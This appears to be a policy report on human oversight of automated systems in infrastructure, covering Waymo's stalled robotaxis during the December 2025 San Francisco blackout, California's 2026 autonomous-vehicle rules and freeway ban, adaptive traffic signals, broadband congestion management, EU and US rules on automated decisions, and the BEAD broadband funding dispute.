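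On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco, according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority. Traffic signals went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, however, the software also requested confirmation from an assistant, and the car waited for the answer before crossing. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution in its early years, when it had fewer cars.

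Waymo (2026) later gave the CPUC a timeline:

- **Noon:** the first signals failed, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems.
- **3 p.m.:** Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
- **5 p.m.:** requests for confirmation rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions.
- **5.55 p.m.:** Waymo suspended rides and accelerated the recall of its cars.

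Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at most 63.

Waymo pointed out that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of dark signals. But the total also omits any car that blocked a junction for 90 seconds. The CPUC had asked how long the stops lasted, and Waymo did not say.

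Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), was more flattering. It reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and it acknowledged a backlog of requests and some congestion. It did not give the number of stops, which Waymo at first told the CPUC was confidential.

KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports testimony from the head of the city's emergency department that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that evening. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company remove the cars.

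Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. It cautioned that the city's records were incomplete, so three is probably a minimum.

Part of the difficulty was that the cars blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that remote assistance may struggle with such a jam if it treats each car separately. Telling the third car in a line to go doesn't help while the first is still waiting. Somebody has to look at the whole street and decide which car should move first.

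Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so the cars have more context and need fewer confirmations. Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that city supervisors questioned the company at a hearing in March 2026 and doubted that its promised changes were enough. Fortune (2025) quoted a warning that thousands of robotaxis could block the roads after an earthquake.

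### Why the backlog grew so fast

A fleet's demand for assistants depends on the number of cars *N*, the number of requests each car makes per hour *r*, and the number of seconds each request takes *t*. The average number of busy assistants is

*N* × *r* × *t* ÷ 3,600

Suppose 1,000 cars each make one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. The requests create 30,000 seconds of work an hour, which keeps about 8 assistants busy. If a power cut raises the rate to 12 requests an hour per car, the same fleet needs about 100 assistants.

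A company needs some spare staff even on a quiet day because requests arrive unevenly. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary as in the standard queueing model, the average request would wait about 34 seconds with nine assistants and less than two seconds with twelve.

Suppose the company has 20 assistants when the power fails. They can answer 2,400 requests an hour, but the cars would make 12,000 if nothing delayed them. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue stops growing once most of the fleet is in it. With 1,000 cars sharing 2,400 answers an hour, each car gets an answer about every 25 minutes. It drives for four and a half minutes and then waits for about 20.

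The company could keep 100 assistants on call, though most would usually have nothing to do. It could also take cars off the road. If 200 cars remained, each making twelve requests an hour, they would need only 20 assistants. Or it could reduce the number of requests. If the software used information about the blackout to lower the rate from twelve requests an hour per car to two, all 1,000 cars would need about 17 assistants.

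Waymo's changes mainly reduce requests, while the new alert should help it remove cars sooner. Reducing requests is easy, but it gives up a human check in the situation Waymo designed the check for. Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often assistants used to catch a mistake at a dark signal, and Waymo gave the CPUC no figure for that.

Waymo appears to have had limited room for a surge in requests. If each request took 30 seconds, its 70 assistants could answer 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 for each of its 3,000 cars. If the 829 cars in the affected area had each made twelve requests an hour, they would have needed 83 assistants. The 30 seconds and the twelve requests are assumptions, and the staffing figure dates from two months later, so this calculation does not reconstruct what happened. Still, trouble in one city could occupy assistants who also serve every other city.

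### Orders from police and firefighters

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. They partly implement a 2024 state law that followed complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. The rules let local emergency officials send a company an electronic order closing an area to its driverless cars, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the order, and no more may enter until the incident ends.

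The two minutes apply to the company's instruction, so the cars may take longer to leave. On the night of the power cut, many would have had to cross dark junctions to get out. Such an order would have helped much more at noon, when cars were still moving, than at 5.30 p.m., when some were waiting for assistants. Officials therefore need to spot a growing problem early, which is hard if only the company can see the queue.

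Since July, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation, and assistants must be able to immobilise the car and follow first responders' instructions. These requirements address the 53-minute wait. They will be hardest to meet in a large emergency, when calls and requests from cars both increase, especially if the same staff handle both.

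In July, police also gained the power to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The notice is weaker than an ordinary ticket. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that it carries no specified penalty. The company has to pass the notice to the DMV, and the police do not have to send a copy, so the DMV may not know if one goes missing.

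The rules also require companies to report when a car becomes immobilised in a traffic lane, but only if someone must retrieve the car or drive it, at the scene or remotely. More than 96 per cent of the long stops during the power cut would therefore fall outside the definition, because the cars eventually drove away. The CPUC collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports. A regulator using only the DMV's measure could conclude that 20 December was a fairly ordinary day.

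### Cities against the state

San Francisco had warned the state about stopped cars long before the power cut. In January 2023 its county transport authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to offer commercial rides citywide. By August the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Some cars had blocked fire engines, and others had driven into emergency scenes. The city could not tell how common such incidents were because Waymo and Cruise, which General Motors owned, did not disclose their counts.

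The CPUC let both companies expand that month. Within days, Cruise cars had stopped dead at junctions and one had collided with a fire engine. At the time the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it negotiated with Cruise, which voluntarily agreed to halve its fleet. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a human driver had knocked her into its path. The DMV withdrew the company's driverless permits amid claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash, and Cruise never resumed the service.

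These events partly support the city, whose firefighters had identified a real problem, but they do not show that cities should issue the permits. A city regulator might not have foreseen the pedestrian's injury either, because it was different from the obstructions the city had documented. The regulator might also have kept out a company whose cars would have prevented other injuries.

The best argument for state control is that cars cross city boundaries. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 100 cities, and a taxi service could hardly operate if each set its own conditions for the software. A city might also use safety as an excuse to protect local taxi companies. The argument for city control is that the city runs the fire service, knows which streets fire engines use, and deals with much of the disruption when a car blocks one.

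Under the 2026 rules, local officials can close an area during an emergency, but the state still controls ordinary service. If a council wanted fewer robotaxis outside a school at 8 a.m. every weekday, it would have to change the street, persuade the company or ask the state to act. Airports have more power than cities because they control access to their own land. Waymo told the CPUC that airport authorities were best placed to control that access.

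The CPUC is also revising its rules for passenger services, and a commissioner issued a proposed decision in September, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026). Other states give cities even less power, and a 2017 Texas law prevents cities from regulating the operation of automated vehicles.

### The freeway restriction

The April rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, area, hours or type of road, which is less drastic than a suspension. In November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways but let them keep operating on city streets.

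Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that the company paused this service in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and was returning to freeways by late July. In between, Waymo issued a recall and told federal regulators about more than a dozen such incidents.

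On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The California DMV's order banning Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways took effect on 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Earlier restrictions and fixes after the May incidents had evidently not solved the problem, as the department also told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

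Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's restriction will last until Waymo proves to the DMV that it has corrected the problem and that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

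Remote assistance seems to have offered little protection in these cases. Waymo has not said whether the three cars on Route 101 requested help before entering the closure. If their software failed to recognise the closure, nothing would have prompted a request. Hiring more assistants would not fix that, although a live feed of planned closures from the state's road crews might.

Waymo emphasises its overall safety record. According to Potter, it claims that its driverless cars have had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, and 95 per cent fewer serious ones, than human drivers would have had over the same distance on comparable roads.

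This large difference is compatible with the DMV's finding, because a crash rate averaged over all roads can be low even when one rare situation remains dangerous. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, so it would not worsen the company's injury figures. The DMV acted on the risk to road workers before there was an injury.

Outside evidence about Waymo's safety is encouraging but limited. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with its own data on human drivers and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. An insurer has good reason to measure claims correctly, but Waymo employees co-wrote the study, and it predates the company's public freeway service.

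The restriction could cause some injuries if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. To weigh that risk, the DMV would need crash rates for freeways alone, and counts of how often the cars encountered closures and how often they entered them. It might still reasonably give extra weight to road workers, who do not choose to ride in a robotaxi and have no car to protect them.

### Traffic signals that advise and signals that act

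Cities have more choice about whether a person approves changes to traffic signals, because timings can work reasonably well for weeks or need revision within seconds. Google's Green Light, which takes the slower approach, uses driving patterns from Google Maps to estimate how traffic moves through a junction. It then recommends changes, such as starting one green light a few seconds earlier so that cars arriving from the previous junction do not have to stop. A city engineer reviews each recommendation and enters the approved changes using the city's existing equipment.

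Google has reported reductions of up to 30 per cent in stops and up to 10 per cent in emissions at junctions. These are the best results, so the average gain could be much smaller. The figures also come from the company that makes the system.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Surtrac, which controls traffic lights by itself. Sensors detect approaching traffic, and a computer at each junction plans the green lights, sends traffic forecasts to neighbouring junctions and revises its plan every few seconds. In a 2013 report on a trial at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, Smith, Barlow and colleagues compared drives along the same routes before and after installation. Travel time fell by about 25 per cent, waiting time by about 40 per cent and the number of stops by about 30 per cent.

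Those results are not directly comparable with Google's, since Pittsburgh's old timings may have been unusually poor. The British system SCOOT, which has adjusted signals automatically since around 1980, reduced delay by about 12 per cent in early trials compared with up-to-date fixed timings. That figure is probably a fairer guide to what continuous adjustment adds where engineers already keep timings up to date. Much of the benefit of either approach may come from replacing timings that nobody has reviewed for years.

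Approving changes to signal timing takes little time when they are infrequent. Suppose 20,000 vehicles pass through a junction each day and a new timing saves each of them 3 seconds. The total saving is nearly 17 hours a day, easily worth ten minutes of an engineer's time. If the recommendation waits a month for approval, however, drivers lose about 500 hours. A controller that revises its plan every 5 seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day at one junction, more than any engineer could approve.

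Engineers set the goal of such a system and its limits, such as the shortest time a pedestrian gets to cross and the longest anyone must wait. In the United States, a separate device called a conflict monitor switches a junction to flashing lights if the controller shows green to two streams that would collide. The monitor works whatever the cause of the failure, which makes it a more dependable safeguard than a person watching a screen.

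The controller's goal is harder to set. Suppose ten cars with one person each are waiting on one road, a bus with 40 people is waiting on another, and one road must wait another 30 seconds. A controller that minimises delay per vehicle holds the bus, which delays its passengers by 1,200 seconds in total, whereas holding the cars would delay their drivers by 300. A council can correct this by telling the engineers to count people instead of vehicles. This gives it control over the loop without having to review each signal change.

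### Rationing capacity on a broadband network

Broadband companies face a similar problem after they build a network. Neighbours share parts of it, and when a shared link fills up, software decides whose data goes first. It makes these choices far too quickly for anyone to approve them.

Comcast, a large American cable company, published unusually precise rules for a system it introduced in 2008. The FCC had ordered it to stop interfering with file-sharing traffic, and the new system ignored which programs customers were using. It worked in three steps, which Comcast engineers described in a 2010 technical paper:

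1. The software checked whether a shared link had averaged more than 80 per cent of its download capacity, or 70 per cent of its upload capacity, for 15 minutes.
2. If so, it looked for customers on that link who had averaged more than 70 per cent of the speed they paid for over the same period.
3. It gave their traffic lower priority until their use fell below 50 per cent for about 15 minutes.

A customer with a 20-megabit plan could therefore lose priority after averaging more than 14 megabits per second, and would regain it after dropping below 10. The gap between the two limits prevented customers from switching between priority levels every few minutes. Lower priority slowed a customer's connection only when the link did not have room for everyone's data.

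People chose every number in these rules beforehand, and anyone could argue about them. Someone might object, for example, that the system penalised a customer for using a speed they had paid for. But nobody needed to review individual cases in real time, because the software could measure the load on a link accurately and a wrong decision usually slowed someone's download for a few minutes.

Limits set in advance are less reliable for driverless cars than for broadband because it is much harder to recognise when a limit applies. Waymo and the DMV agreed that cars should stay out of closed construction zones, but the cars entered them. A broadband company can also add capacity until it no longer has to ration, which a crowded city usually cannot do. By 2018, Comcast had switched off its congestion management system.

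## What the law requires and whom it puts in charge

No law required Comcast to have a person approve its software's decisions about whose data to slow. The law usually requires human oversight when a decision concerns a particular person, when a system could injure someone, or when a government spends public money. Decisions about which areas get broadband often involve only public money. Spending laws tend to name the official who decides, but they give little guidance on how far that official may rely on software.

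### Decisions about a person

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, an organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, permitted by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. It must also protect the person's rights, which normally means explaining the decision, hearing their side and letting them ask a human to reconsider.

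The word "solely" creates the rubber-stamp loophole that Green criticised, but courts have narrowed it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. Earlier that year the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had little more than a symbolic role in cutting off drivers whom the company's software had flagged for suspected fraud.

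The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to define human review that is more than symbolic. Its consultation paper, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on guidelines, research and the few court decisions available. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* lists the paper's four subjects as human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. Under the final guidance, published in July 2025, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

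Suppose software rejects a loan application because the applicant's income fell last year. A reviewer who can ask about the fall, and learns that the applicant was on parental leave, may reach a different decision, while one who sees only the same income figure has nothing to add. This fits the evidence that reviewers do better with independent information. The guidance shows how the regulator is likely to judge an organisation's human review, although it is not itself law.

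### Risks to safety

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes a broader duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

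A human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene, can satisfy Article 14, which does not generally require a person to approve each decision. This makes the rule workable for systems that act within seconds. But reviewers can still make a system's results worse, even if it includes every feature on the list.

An annex to the act lists the high-risk uses, and two of them matter for infrastructure. The first covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The act's examples include systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in data centres. The second covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether individuals qualify for essential benefits and services.

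These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU published a postponement on 24 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, although the act originally required public authorities' existing systems to comply by August 2030.

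Some American states also regulate AI that controls critical infrastructure. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires an operator to write a reasonable risk management policy for such a system, taking account of a recognised standard such as the federal government's AI risk framework. The operator may write the policy after it starts using the system. The act also makes it harder for the state to restrict private computing. An operator's policy may include a way to return to manual control, but writing a policy is a much weaker duty than Article 14's requirement that people be able to stop the system. Neither law seems to cover software that only decides where to build a new network.

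### Whether a broadband model counts

Suppose an EU country copied BEAD and trained a model on past projects to rank villages for funding. The model would count as AI under the AI Act because it infers its rules from data. The act would not cover a formula written entirely by people, and an optimiser would be a borderline case.

The village model would probably not be high-risk. The infrastructure entry covers systems that help keep a network safe, and this model only selects where to build one. The benefits entry covers decisions about individuals, whereas this model ranks places. Article 22 of the GDPR has much the same limit. A resident could argue that a decision about a single farmhouse is a decision about the family living there, and that broadband is now an essential service. That argument would be much stronger if the model used each household's income or payment history.

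European law may entitle a household to a human review if a trained model wrongly denies it a €20 monthly subsidy for its internet bill. But probably neither law gives that right to the residents of a village of 500 homes that loses a €2 million network because a similar model wrongly ranked it below the cut-off.

This distinction has a reasonable defence. A person refused a benefit often knows facts that nobody else does, so a hearing can correct the decision. A village's ranking depends more on costs and coverage, which a council can investigate, and on priorities that elected politicians should set. The defence is weaker where residents cannot challenge the coverage data, as in BEAD's state process.

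### The American test for high-impact AI

The US federal government applies a test that could cover more of these decisions. The test is in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president. Under the memo, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include critical infrastructure, public safety, and the access of "an individual or entity" to government programmes and critical services.

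The word "entity" matters for broadband because a company that loses a grant is an entity but not a person. A learned model that NTIA used to reject bids could therefore be high-impact. The memorandum also presumes that AI in traffic control systems is high-impact if it is a principal basis for an agency's decisions. An agency can overcome that presumption only in writing.

Adding a reviewer does not exempt a system from the memorandum, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. This avoids the problem with "solely" in Article 22, but "principal basis" is still open to some interpretation. The Virginia Tech model's output would be the principal basis for a correction if the model deleted coverage claims automatically. But if the FCC used the model only to choose which claims to inspect, the principal basis would probably be the inspectors' findings.

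The table gives the likely position under each set of rules. The last column assumes that a federal agency uses the tool.

| Tool | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act: high-risk? | M-25-21: high-impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula that divides money among states | No | No, because it is not AI | No, because people wrote all its rules |
| Optimiser that finds the cheapest set of bids | Not for companies | Probably not | Probably not, if people wrote all its rules |
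| Learned model that removes homes from a list of eligible locations | Arguable | Probably not | Probably |
| Learned model that decides which households get help with internet bills | Yes, if nobody meaningfully reviews it | Probably, if the help counts as essential | Yes |
| Learned controller for traffic signals | No | Yes, if it is a safety component | Presumed so |

M-25-21 covers learned systems, however simple, but not systems that follow only rules written by people. A model that fits a single line through past construction costs would therefore count as AI, even though a cost model with thousands of handwritten assumptions would not. This distinction is a poor guide to risk, since the memorandum's safeguards would not have applied to Robodebt's income averaging, which was a simple rule written by people.

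For high-impact AI, an agency must do the following:

- **Test the system before use**, in a way that reflects the results expected in practice.
- **Write an impact assessment.** Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named person must sign to accept the risk.
- **Monitor the system**, with periodic human review, to catch harm or changes in performance.
- **Train and assess its operators** so that they can interpret the output and act on it.
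- **Provide suitable human oversight**, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- **Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal**, where appropriate.
- **Invite feedback** from users and the public, where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. But small pilots can avoid most of the requirements, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer cannot delegate that power, and the agency must normally publish a summary of each waiver.

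These requirements come close to the written justification that Green wanted, but an agency approves its own system and does not have to show that its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. The memorandum also gives the public no enforceable rights, so a company that never received the promised review could not sue on that basis alone.

Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI every year. An earlier Commerce Department inventory listed NTIA research tools that estimate speech quality on calls and identify obstacles to radio signals, which are unrelated to choosing broadband projects. Even a perfect federal inventory would reveal little about how states choose BEAD's winners, because state broadband offices run the competitions and the memorandum applies only to federal agencies and those acting on their behalf. The memorandum also does not cover BEAD's formula and cost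 comparison, which are rules that people wrote.

### Spending public money

Before a state can use its BEAD money, the law requires the assistant secretary who heads NTIA to find that the proposed spending is in the public interest, serves the law's purposes and falls within a list of permitted uses. The law does not specify what evidence the assistant secretary must examine or whether software may do most of the review.

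The law also makes the official's decisions hard to challenge. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, explains that Congress exempted these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which courts can strike down arbitrary agency decisions. Only the federal district court in Washington, DC, can hear a challenge, and it must uphold the decision unless it finds corruption, fraud or similar misconduct.

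Suppose a state discovers that NTIA rejected a fibre project because a cost model recorded a mountain as flat land. Ordinarily, the state could argue that relying on such an obvious error was arbitrary, but under the BEAD law an honest mistake would probably not be enough to overturn the decision. The state would have to persuade NTIA or seek help from Congress, since auditors can expose an error but cannot reverse the award.

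Congress presumably wanted to keep lawsuits from delaying construction for years, which is a good reason to put some limit on court review. But Congress could have let courts review serious factual errors within a short deadline. As written, the law makes a person responsible for each approval but gives outsiders little power to test that person's reasons.

### BEAD money and state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that would use this approval power to influence how states regulate AI. The order instructs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court or withhold money. Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order cannot cancel those laws, because a president generally cannot override them without Congress.

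The order gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and to make states with such laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". These funds are for uses other than building networks, such as training people to use the internet or helping them buy devices. The order also required all agencies to assess whether they could attach similar conditions to other grants.

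Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* reports that the list had to include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 AI law, which aimed to prevent discrimination by algorithms. That law would have let people appeal important automated decisions, including some about essential government services, with human review where technically feasible. The order's threat to withhold broadband money could therefore have discouraged a state from requiring human oversight.

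#### What has happened since

In January 2026, the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI laws, but the broadband part of the order has moved slowly. On 6 March, NTIA's head postponed the guidance to consider comments and consult state officials again, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that the Commerce Department had published neither its list of state laws nor the funding rules.

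In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing AI laws despite the order. Colorado, however, had repealed its law by July, when a federal proposal still singled it out, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

When NTIA announced the new building round in September, it left other uses of the money to later guidance. A spokesperson said the agency first wanted a better idea of what the round would cost (Broadband Breakfast, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) describes a letter from six senators of both parties and an independent, who were still asking for that guidance at the end of the month.

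The delay could last until about 10 August 2027 if states and NTIA take all the time the September timetable allows for the new round.

The new round also affects how much money the administration can threaten to withhold. Michael Santorelli, who heads a communications policy institute at New York Law School, estimated from public coverage data that the round could cover up to a million more locations and cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion of the $21 billion. An NTIA slide deck put the number of locations closer to 477,000, which at the same cost per location would leave about $17 billion to $18 billion.

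#### The arguments over the condition

The administration bases its argument on the words "public interest". It reasons that AI services increase demand for fast connections, so a state law that holds back AI could make a publicly funded network less useful. The order also claims that a patchwork of state rules threatens BEAD's goal of universal service. On this view, NTIA may consider a state's AI laws when it decides whether the state's spending plan serves the programme.

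The link is real but weak, because a family needs a connection for school, work and medical appointments whatever its state requires of AI companies. McGrail adds that the argument has no clear limit, because NTIA could use it to withhold money from a state that restricts cryptocurrency, which also uses the internet. McGrail works for the lobbying arm of an AI safety organisation and used to advise the Commerce Department's deputy secretary, so he is not neutral, but the point does not depend on his neutrality.

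McGrail's main objection is based on the law's structure. Congress fixed each state's share by formula and required NTIA to redistribute unused money by formula too. NTIA can reject a plan that costs too much or uses inadequate technology. If it could also refuse a state its share because of an unrelated law, an official could override the formula for almost any reason. The BEAD law never mentions AI, and he also relies on Supreme Court rulings that Congress must state the conditions of a grant clearly and must clearly authorise an agency to decide questions of vast economic and political importance.

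In June 2025, lawmakers considered a proposal in a large budget bill to use BEAD money to press states into pausing their AI laws, but they removed it. Its removal makes it harder to argue that Congress wanted NTIA to impose such a condition, though it does not prove what the 2021 law means.

A claim that the order coerces states looks weaker. The Supreme Court has struck down a threat to withhold money worth more than 10 per cent of a state's budget. McGrail calculates that West Virginia's non-deployment money, some $570 million, equals about 2.8 per cent of its $20.4 billion annual budget. That is a lot for a small state, but it is a one-off sum and a much smaller share of the budget than in the earlier case.

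The BEAD law's limits on court review may help the administration more than the administration's reading of "public interest" does. To avoid those limits, states would have to argue that a condition outside NTIA's authority is not a decision under the BEAD law. McGrail notes that the Supreme Court has recently taken a narrow view of such arguments. States could therefore struggle to get a court to hear their case, even if it is the stronger one.

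Bullock expects the threat of lost funding to affect state AI laws more than anything else in the order. He quotes two conservative commentators who argued that rural states with small budgets need BEAD money, while California and New York "can afford to take a pass". California's recent behaviour casts some doubt on this. BEAD already requires states to agree not to hold participating companies to price rules or to net neutrality laws, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* explains that this agreement covers a company's operations throughout the state, including places where it receives no grant.

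Consumer advocates urged California to refuse BEAD funding. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the state accepted $1.4 billion in November but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law. Even a rich state may find the money hard to turn down. States might likewise accept the money and dispute an AI condition.

### Where companies build with their own money

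Companies also use software to decide where to build without a subsidy. The infrastructure act's BEAD provisions do not govern those decisions, but the act also told the FCC to prevent digital discrimination. In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules against practices that give people worse access to broadband because of their income, race, ethnicity, colour, religion or national origin. The rules cover unequal effects as well as deliberate discrimination, unless a company can justify the practice on technical or economic grounds.

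Suppose a network costs $1,000 a home to build, and each subscriber brings in $400 a year after running costs. If 60 per cent of homes in a rich district subscribe, the company recovers its money in about four years. If 35 per cent subscribe in a poor district, recovery takes about seven years. Software that selects only projects that recover their cost within five years will choose the rich district, even if it uses no data on income.

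A rule against deliberate discrimination would probably not cover this decision. Under the FCC's broader rule, the company would have to show that serving the poor district was not economically feasible. That would be difficult if it had accepted a seven-year payback elsewhere. The company could not excuse itself by blaming the software, since its managers chose the five-year limit. But the rules do not require a person to approve each building decision.

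The rules currently have little practical force. Industry groups challenged them in the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which heard arguments in September 2024. Brendan Carr, who voted against them as a commissioner, became the FCC's chairman in January 2025. That April, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination. Whatever the court decides, the present FCC is unlikely to pursue a company over the effects of the model it uses to decide where to build. A later commission could still try again under Congress's instruction to prevent digital discrimination.

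### What an agency can put in a contract

An agency that buys software can write some of the missing controls into the contract. M-25-21 advises federal agencies to keep sufficient rights to government data, avoid dependence on one vendor and stop the vendor from using the data to improve its commercial products without permission. The National Law Review notes that a companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers the purchase of AI. FAS, a science policy organisation formerly named the Federation of American Scientists, has found that agencies and vendors struggle to combine such guidance with older purchasing rules, especially when deciding how early to assess risk. It makes sense to do much of the assessment before signing, while the agency can still choose another vendor.

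A state broadband office buying a cost model or a scoring program could ask for these terms:

| Term | What the vendor agrees to | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | The agency or an independent expert may examine the model, its data and its settings | Nobody can tell whether a high estimate reflects hilly terrain or the vendor's assumptions |
| Logs | The system records its inputs, version, output and any human change for each decision | An auditor cannot reconstruct an award, as happened with NTIA's revenue figures |
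| Explanations | The system shows which factors determined a result, in terms an applicant can check | A losing bidder does not know what to dispute |
| Override authority | Officials may replace any result, and the software recalculates the rest of the plan | Changing one award makes another impossible or more expensive |
| Control of changes | The vendor gives notice before an update, lets the agency test it and keeps the old version | The same application gets a different score after retraining |

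These terms cost money, and a vendor may charge more for keeping old versions. A small company may be unable to provide detailed logs. The contract for a simple map-checking tool that only suggests homes to inspect may need little more than a log and notice of updates. Audit rights are worth more for a model whose output can determine millions of dollars in awards.

M-25-21 requires a federal agency to test high-impact AI even when the vendor refuses to reveal the model. The agency can send the system queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and examine the results. For example, it could submit the same project twice, changing only the slope of the land, to check whether slope affects the estimated cost of that project.

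The agency should run the tests itself if it can. A vendor that receives the test data could adjust its model to do well on them, or run a different version from the one it sells. Testing from outside can also miss rare errors. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen homes, its true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, or 500 mistakes in 50,000 homes. The agency also cannot learn from such tests why the model made a particular error.

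An agency that buys a secret model can be sued over its use, as Houston's school district was. The district rated teachers using software from the company SAS, which would not disclose the details teachers needed to recalculate their scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. A company seeking its first broadband grant would have a weaker claim than the teachers, who had a legal interest in keeping their jobs.

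In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman was entitled to a clear explanation of how an automated credit check had used her data. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract after the check. The court said that a complex formula alone would not be enough. If the credit company believed an explanation would expose trade secrets, it had to show the information to the regulator or the court, which would decide how much she could see.

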